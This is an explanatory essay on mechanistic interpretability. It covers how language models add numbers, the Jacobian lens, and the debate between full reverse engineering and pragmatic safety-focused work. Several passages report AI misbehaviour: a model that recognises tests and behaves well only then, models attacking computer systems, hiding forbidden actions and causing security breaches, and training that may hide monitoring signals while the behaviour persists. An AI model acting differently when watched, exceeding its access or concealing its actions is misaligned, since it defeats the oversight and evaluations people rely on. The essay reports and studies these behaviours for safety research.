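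As with the legal moves in Othello, a good test of whether a set of heuristics counts as an algorithm is whether a short description generates the rules. The description should also predict what happens when someone interferes with them. Having many heuristics isn't enough, because a long enough list of rules could describe almost any computation. These 28 neurons come close to passing the test. One line describes them: "For each period, find the angle of the sum, then choose the number that best fits all the angles." This description also correctly predicts the effect of removing the neurons for odd and even.

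The one-line description covers only part of the model. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answers only by making their changes to the circles ten times stronger than the natural signal, which suggests that other components also contribute. They did not study how the model converts 14 to February, and they don't assume that other models have the same mechanism. The description also doesn't explain the unreliable neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found. The evidence favours an approximate algorithm, different from the one taught in schools, that produces a discrete result and is supplemented by heuristics.

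### Longer numbers

Testing a model on unfamiliar sums should help distinguish the schoolbook method from its rivals. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and a model may have seen many of them in training, so correct answers to these prove little. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports that Llama-3 8B also gets about 99% of sums right when the numbers have up to three digits and the answer fits in a single token. A ten-digit number takes several tokens, so the model has to line up the tokens of the two numbers and pass carries between them. Circles with periods up to 100 don't provide a way to do either.

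*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models from 2025 on adding longer numbers, and all of them did poorly as the numbers grew. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the first, the model misaligned the numbers. These errors often recurred at regular intervals as the numbers got longer, which may reflect how tokenizers group digits. In the second, the model carried when the digits summed to 9 or failed to carry when they summed to 10.

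The borderline errors were largely consistent with an independent chance p of failure at each such column. A sum with n of them then comes out right with probability

(1 − p)^n

If each borderline column has an independent 1% chance of error, a sum with 20 of them comes out right 82% of the time. A program that compared each total with 10 would handle 9 and 10 as easily as any other total, but a noisy signal compared with a threshold would fail at exactly those two. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues that attributes off-by-one errors in ten-digit addition to noise pushing an internal carry signal over a boundary. On this evidence, the models have something like a carry for long numbers, but it is continuous and doesn't settle reliably on 0 or 1.

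The tokenizer also limits how far these findings can transfer. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2 9B needs some further method to assemble digits into numbers, because it gives every digit its own token. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions, because the schoolbook method depends on separate digits.

Transformers can learn to represent carries explicitly under the right conditions. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on multiplication problems with a space before each digit of the answer. The hidden state at each space encoded the incoming carry, and the model predicted the next digit from that state. The paper argues that large language models lack such a representation because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

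### Carrying in writing

A model can also carry out an algorithm in text by writing intermediate results before its answer. Each written token allows another pass through the layers, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment on tracking states. Writing a token also turns a continuous signal into a definite symbol, so the text "carry 1" contains exactly 1 rather than a value such as 0.93. Steps written before the answer can influence it, unlike Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, which came afterward.

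*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares the carries that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct writes out with those in its hidden states, using two-, four- and six-digit sums. The model's developers released versions from several stages of training. Linear probes could decode the carries from the hidden states about equally well before and after the final stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

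Dalton's attempts to change the internal carries mostly failed. They used pairs of problems in which flipping one carry should change one digit of the answer and leave the rest alone. Distributed alignment search produced the right answer in 1.6% of 64 cases before reinforcement learning and 12.5% afterwards. Replacing the full activations in one layer, just before the model worked on the relevant column, never succeeded. As in Mueller and colleagues' experiments, the model may not use such a carry, or it may store it in a form that these methods miss.

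The written carries had a clearer effect. Dalton blocked the model's attention to parts of its own reasoning and let it continue. Hiding only the sentence that used a carry had little more effect than hiding a random sentence, probably because the previous sentence already contained the carry. In the final model, hiding both sentences changed the corresponding digit significantly more often than hiding two random sentences. Hiding both also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the lost carry can't fully explain the effect.

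Reinforcement learning also seems to have improved the written reasoning itself. All three versions of the model that Dalton tested were more accurate when given reasoning written by the final version than by an earlier one. The models may have calculated from that text, used it to check their work or copied an answer from it. Dalton knows of no study that has shown that a reasoning model internally uses a conventional algorithm, such as schoolbook addition.

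## Whether full reverse engineering is still the aim

Early in 2025, many of the field's leading researchers still defended the original aim. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that reverse engineering is necessary because AI systems and people use different representations. Its co-authors included Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey at Anthropic. By December 2026, both researchers' teams had shifted mostly to other goals.

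### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. The team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including its own. It now starts from a problem that it thinks matters for the safety of very capable AI, then looks for a "proxy task", a related task on today's models with a measurable result. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the reverse-engineering project is "probably dead".

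The team gave several technical reasons. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away. Superposition can extend across layers, and self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret. Models designed to be readable, like Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers, show no sign of becoming efficient enough for the most capable systems. Those systems also now work over many turns and call outside tools, so researchers would have to explain a procedure that extends beyond a single prediction.

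The team spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, but nobody knew how small the error needed to be. Testing specific predictions was a more informative way to measure progress. For example, the team expected a classifier built on a few learned features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this turned out to be mostly false.

Google DeepMind's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for "this is a test" and subtracted it from the model's hidden states. The measured rate rose to about 8%. The researchers didn't need to know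 how the model recognises a test to do this. The direction may also have carried something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it may have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely but says researchers should check for it.

The team wants reverse engineering to continue as "one bet among several". It thinks a network has some legible structure that accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matters for performance. The team is willing to leave that tail unexplained. It answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether this amounts to giving up, and concedes that, strictly speaking, it is giving up on complete reverse engineering.

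### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team had also aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the previous year. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with descriptions of model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

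Lindsey's reasons concern new demands more than the failure of old methods. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write down less of their reasoning, monitors have to inspect the activations. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to each incident, and an explanation can be useful to them even if it falls far short of an algorithm.

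One newer kind of description uses ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a written description and another to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it, and other methods supported this. But *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the new direction, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the description, and the model writing it may make things up.

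### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used on neurons. In *the logit lens zoo* (2026), the blogger mischief loosely defines a lens as anything that turns activations into output a person can partly interpret, usually a probability for each token.

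The simplest version, the logit lens, multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. This can mislead, because those layers may move information from one direction to another. The Jacobian lens accounts for this with a matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian), which records how a small nudge in a middle layer moves the final hidden state on average. If J is this matrix for a layer, h is a hidden state in that layer and U is the unembedding matrix, then

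token scores = U · J · h

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, and in the final layer the first number is the logit for "Spanish" and the second is the logit for "French". Suppose also that raising the first number by 1 in a middle layer changes the final state by (0.1, 0.8) on average, while raising the second by 1 changes it by (0.9, 0.2). For a middle hidden state of (0, 2), the logit lens gives "Spanish" a score of 0 and "French" 2. The Jacobian lens gives "Spanish" 1.8 and "French" 0.4, because the later layers mostly turn the second number into a signal for "Spanish".

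In this way, Gurnee and colleagues read out concepts that the model is ready to put into words but that may never appear in its output. They compare these to the thoughts a person can report and reason with, as opposed to automatic processing such as keeping one's balance, and take no position on whether models have experiences. *J-Space*, an explainer, describes an experiment in which the researchers interfered with the model's representation of "Spanish". This disrupted its ability to report the language and reason flexibly about it, but not its automatic processing of the language. The lens therefore finds a representation the model uses, though the model also has another route to the same fact, which the intervention doesn't affect.

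The lens gives the combined effect of the later layers but not the individual steps, so even a perfect reading would not be an algorithm. For example, the derivative is 6 whether one layer doubles a signal and the next triples it, or the first leaves it unchanged and the second multiplies it by six. The lens also doesn't show which heads and neurons produced the concept.

Averaging can also hide a step entirely. If a later layer multiplies two values, x and y, the derivative with respect to x is y. If y averages to zero across inputs, so does the derivative, even though x affects the output whenever y is not zero. The central step of the Clock algorithm for modular addition is multiplying values from the two numbers being added, so an average over all input pairs would miss it.

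In October, Anthropic presented an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. It is better at finding the intermediate variables in a model's reasoning, but the result is still one matrix per layer, so it has the same basic limits. A reading such as "Simba" halfway through the *Lion King* riddle would be a good candidate for a discrete variable, and researchers could then use patching to look for the steps around it.

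### The case for continuing

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives his personal view, not OpenAI's. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, but together they can suggest a misleading picture. A proper debugger lets the programmer see many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and he argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

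Google DeepMind had argued that research without measurable tasks easily goes wrong. Gao replies that ambitious work also has good measures. One is to replace a model's activations with values simulated from their explanations and see whether performance drops. Another is causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is correct and complete, the model should perform as well as before. In December 2025, every existing method scored exactly zero on the strictest tests Gao could think of, so researchers had to use weaker ones. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues have made progress on the first measure by simulating neurons, but only one at a time.

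Gao sees progress in the size of the circuits. The 2022 circuit for names in GPT-2 needed 26 whole attention heads, each with 64 dimensions. The circuits in sparse transformers handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and single dimensions of attention heads. The comparison favours the sparse models, as Gao partly acknowledges, because they were trained to be readable and GPT-2 was not. Gao's next goal is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which might reveal recurring patterns that make GPT-2 easier to explain.

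Some readers thought the practical approach was more limited. If developers use a signal inside the model to detect bad behaviour and then train the model to remove that behaviour, training may instead hide the signal while the behaviour continues. One reader argued that a deeper understanding would help developers correct the cause, and might be harder to evade. This is plausible, but an incomplete explanation could have the same weakness, because training might shift the behaviour into the part of the model that nobody has explained.

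*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a different complaint, that methods using a model's internals take more resources than prompting it but have to beat prompting on the same tasks. The research that continues is then whatever scored best, which may not be what produced the most understanding.

### Handing the experiments to AI agents

The size of the task looks less discouraging if AI agents can do some of the work. Cammarata wants researchers to study a network's own neurons and circuits, and to test explanations with experiments "at agentic scale". Tigges and colleagues have already used agents to describe neurons and to write texts that activate them. Google DeepMind counts delegating some investigations to agents among the field's successes.

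A small project shows how much less human effort experiments now take. For *J-space, open models*, Elie gave some questions about the Jacobian lens to Anthropic's model Fable, which suggested further experiments and ran them almost autonomously. The six experiments examined, among other things, when the structure forms during training and whether it transfers between models. Elie would never have had time to run them by hand, but is not an expert in the field and warns that the designs may not make sense to someone who is.

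The main risk, as that warning suggests, is that an agent testing thousands of explanations will find some that pass by chance, as would a researcher testing every neuron in GPT-2 small. Agents can also run the necessary controls with little effort, such as tests on random weights and fresh prompts, but someone has to choose controls that fit the claim. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), by CarolusRenniusVitellius, argues that the field still lacks a clear account of what computation in a network consists of, including what counts as a circuit. More experiments alone won't settle that. Automation is therefore a good reason to expect many more tested explanations of parts of models, but a weaker reason to expect a complete explanation of a model.

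Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, may get to try its methods on more capable models. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside groups in a pilot programme to assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. The other three are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Such access could help show whether the neuron methods work on companies' models with unpublished architectures, a question testingthewaters raised.

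OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches that summer. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. OpenAI's interest shows commercial demand for explanations, but it isn't evidence that Cammarata is right. The talks also make it fair to question Goodfire's independence as an assessor. OpenAI's rules for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

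### Can a complex system have a short explanation?

The strongest objection in principle is that no short explanation of a large network exists. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued this in 2025 in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. In their view, large networks are complex systems whose behaviour comes from a huge number of interacting parts and can't be compressed into a mechanism simple enough for a person to grasp. They would rather study a model's higher-level patterns.

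At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. A 500-page book holds about 1.5 megabytes of text, so a book that explained the model completely would have to be about 93,000 times shorter than the weights. Most long strings of bits can't be compressed much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but only 2^(k+1) − 1 descriptions of k bits or fewer.

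Trained weights are not a random string, however, and an explanation only has to account for what the network does, not reproduce its weights. A formula and five frequencies were enough to explain nearly all of the modular addition network's behaviour. A language model also knows facts that no formula can produce, such as that Paris is the capital of France, so a complete account of its knowledge has to contain a very long list of facts. The procedure for using the list may still be short, such as finding the state that contains a city and then that state's capital. The objection is therefore convincing against a short explanation of a whole language model, but not against short explanations of particular abilities.

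One of Gao's readers took the objection further. People could perhaps look up details as needed instead of holding the whole explanation in mind, but to be certain of an answer, they would still have to show that nothing else in the model overturns it, which again requires knowing all the detail. Strong evidence is a more realistic goal than certainty, though backup heads and heads that work against the right answer make even that difficult. The reader asked why a project with this lesser goal should be called ambitious.

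This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to guarantee that a model will never do something. It matters less to someone who wants to know why the model usually does something, since a partial mechanism can be enough to explain that and to derive testable predictions. Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether each region of the data might have its own explanation, with no single explanation for all of them. The circuits for completing names vary with the wording of the prompt, which suggests that this already happens in small models.

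Partial explanations have also had practical uses. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, an alternative to transformers, and credits causal abstraction with better ways of steering language models. These examples are evidence against the claim that interpretability is useless, but they don't show that a complete explanation is possible.

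### Facts and priorities

Much of the dispute between Gao and Google DeepMind is about priorities, which the experiments so far do not settle. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five, because very capable AI might arrive that soon. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks it would be valuable enough to justify a large, risky effort. Neither wants the whole field to follow one approach, and the reader who called full understanding unattainable still wanted most of the ambitious research to continue.

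They also make different factual assumptions. Google DeepMind counts superposition among the main obstacles, while Cammarata thinks it was largely a misreading. Tests on neurons can settle part of this disagreement, but not how much depends on combinations of neurons. Gao expects patterns found in small models to make larger ones easier to explain. So far, the evidence for this is stronger for general algorithms, such as induction, than for the exact components that carry them out.

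The most important question is how much of a model's behaviour depends on the messy heuristics that Google DeepMind is willing to leave unexplained. Researchers could measure this by replacing every part they claim to understand with its explanation and testing what the model can still do, especially on unusual prompts. The unexplained part may be safe to ignore if the model fails mainly on rare trivia, but if it fails when deciding whether to deceive someone or break a rule, explaining only the parts that are easy to understand would omit what safety researchers most need to know.
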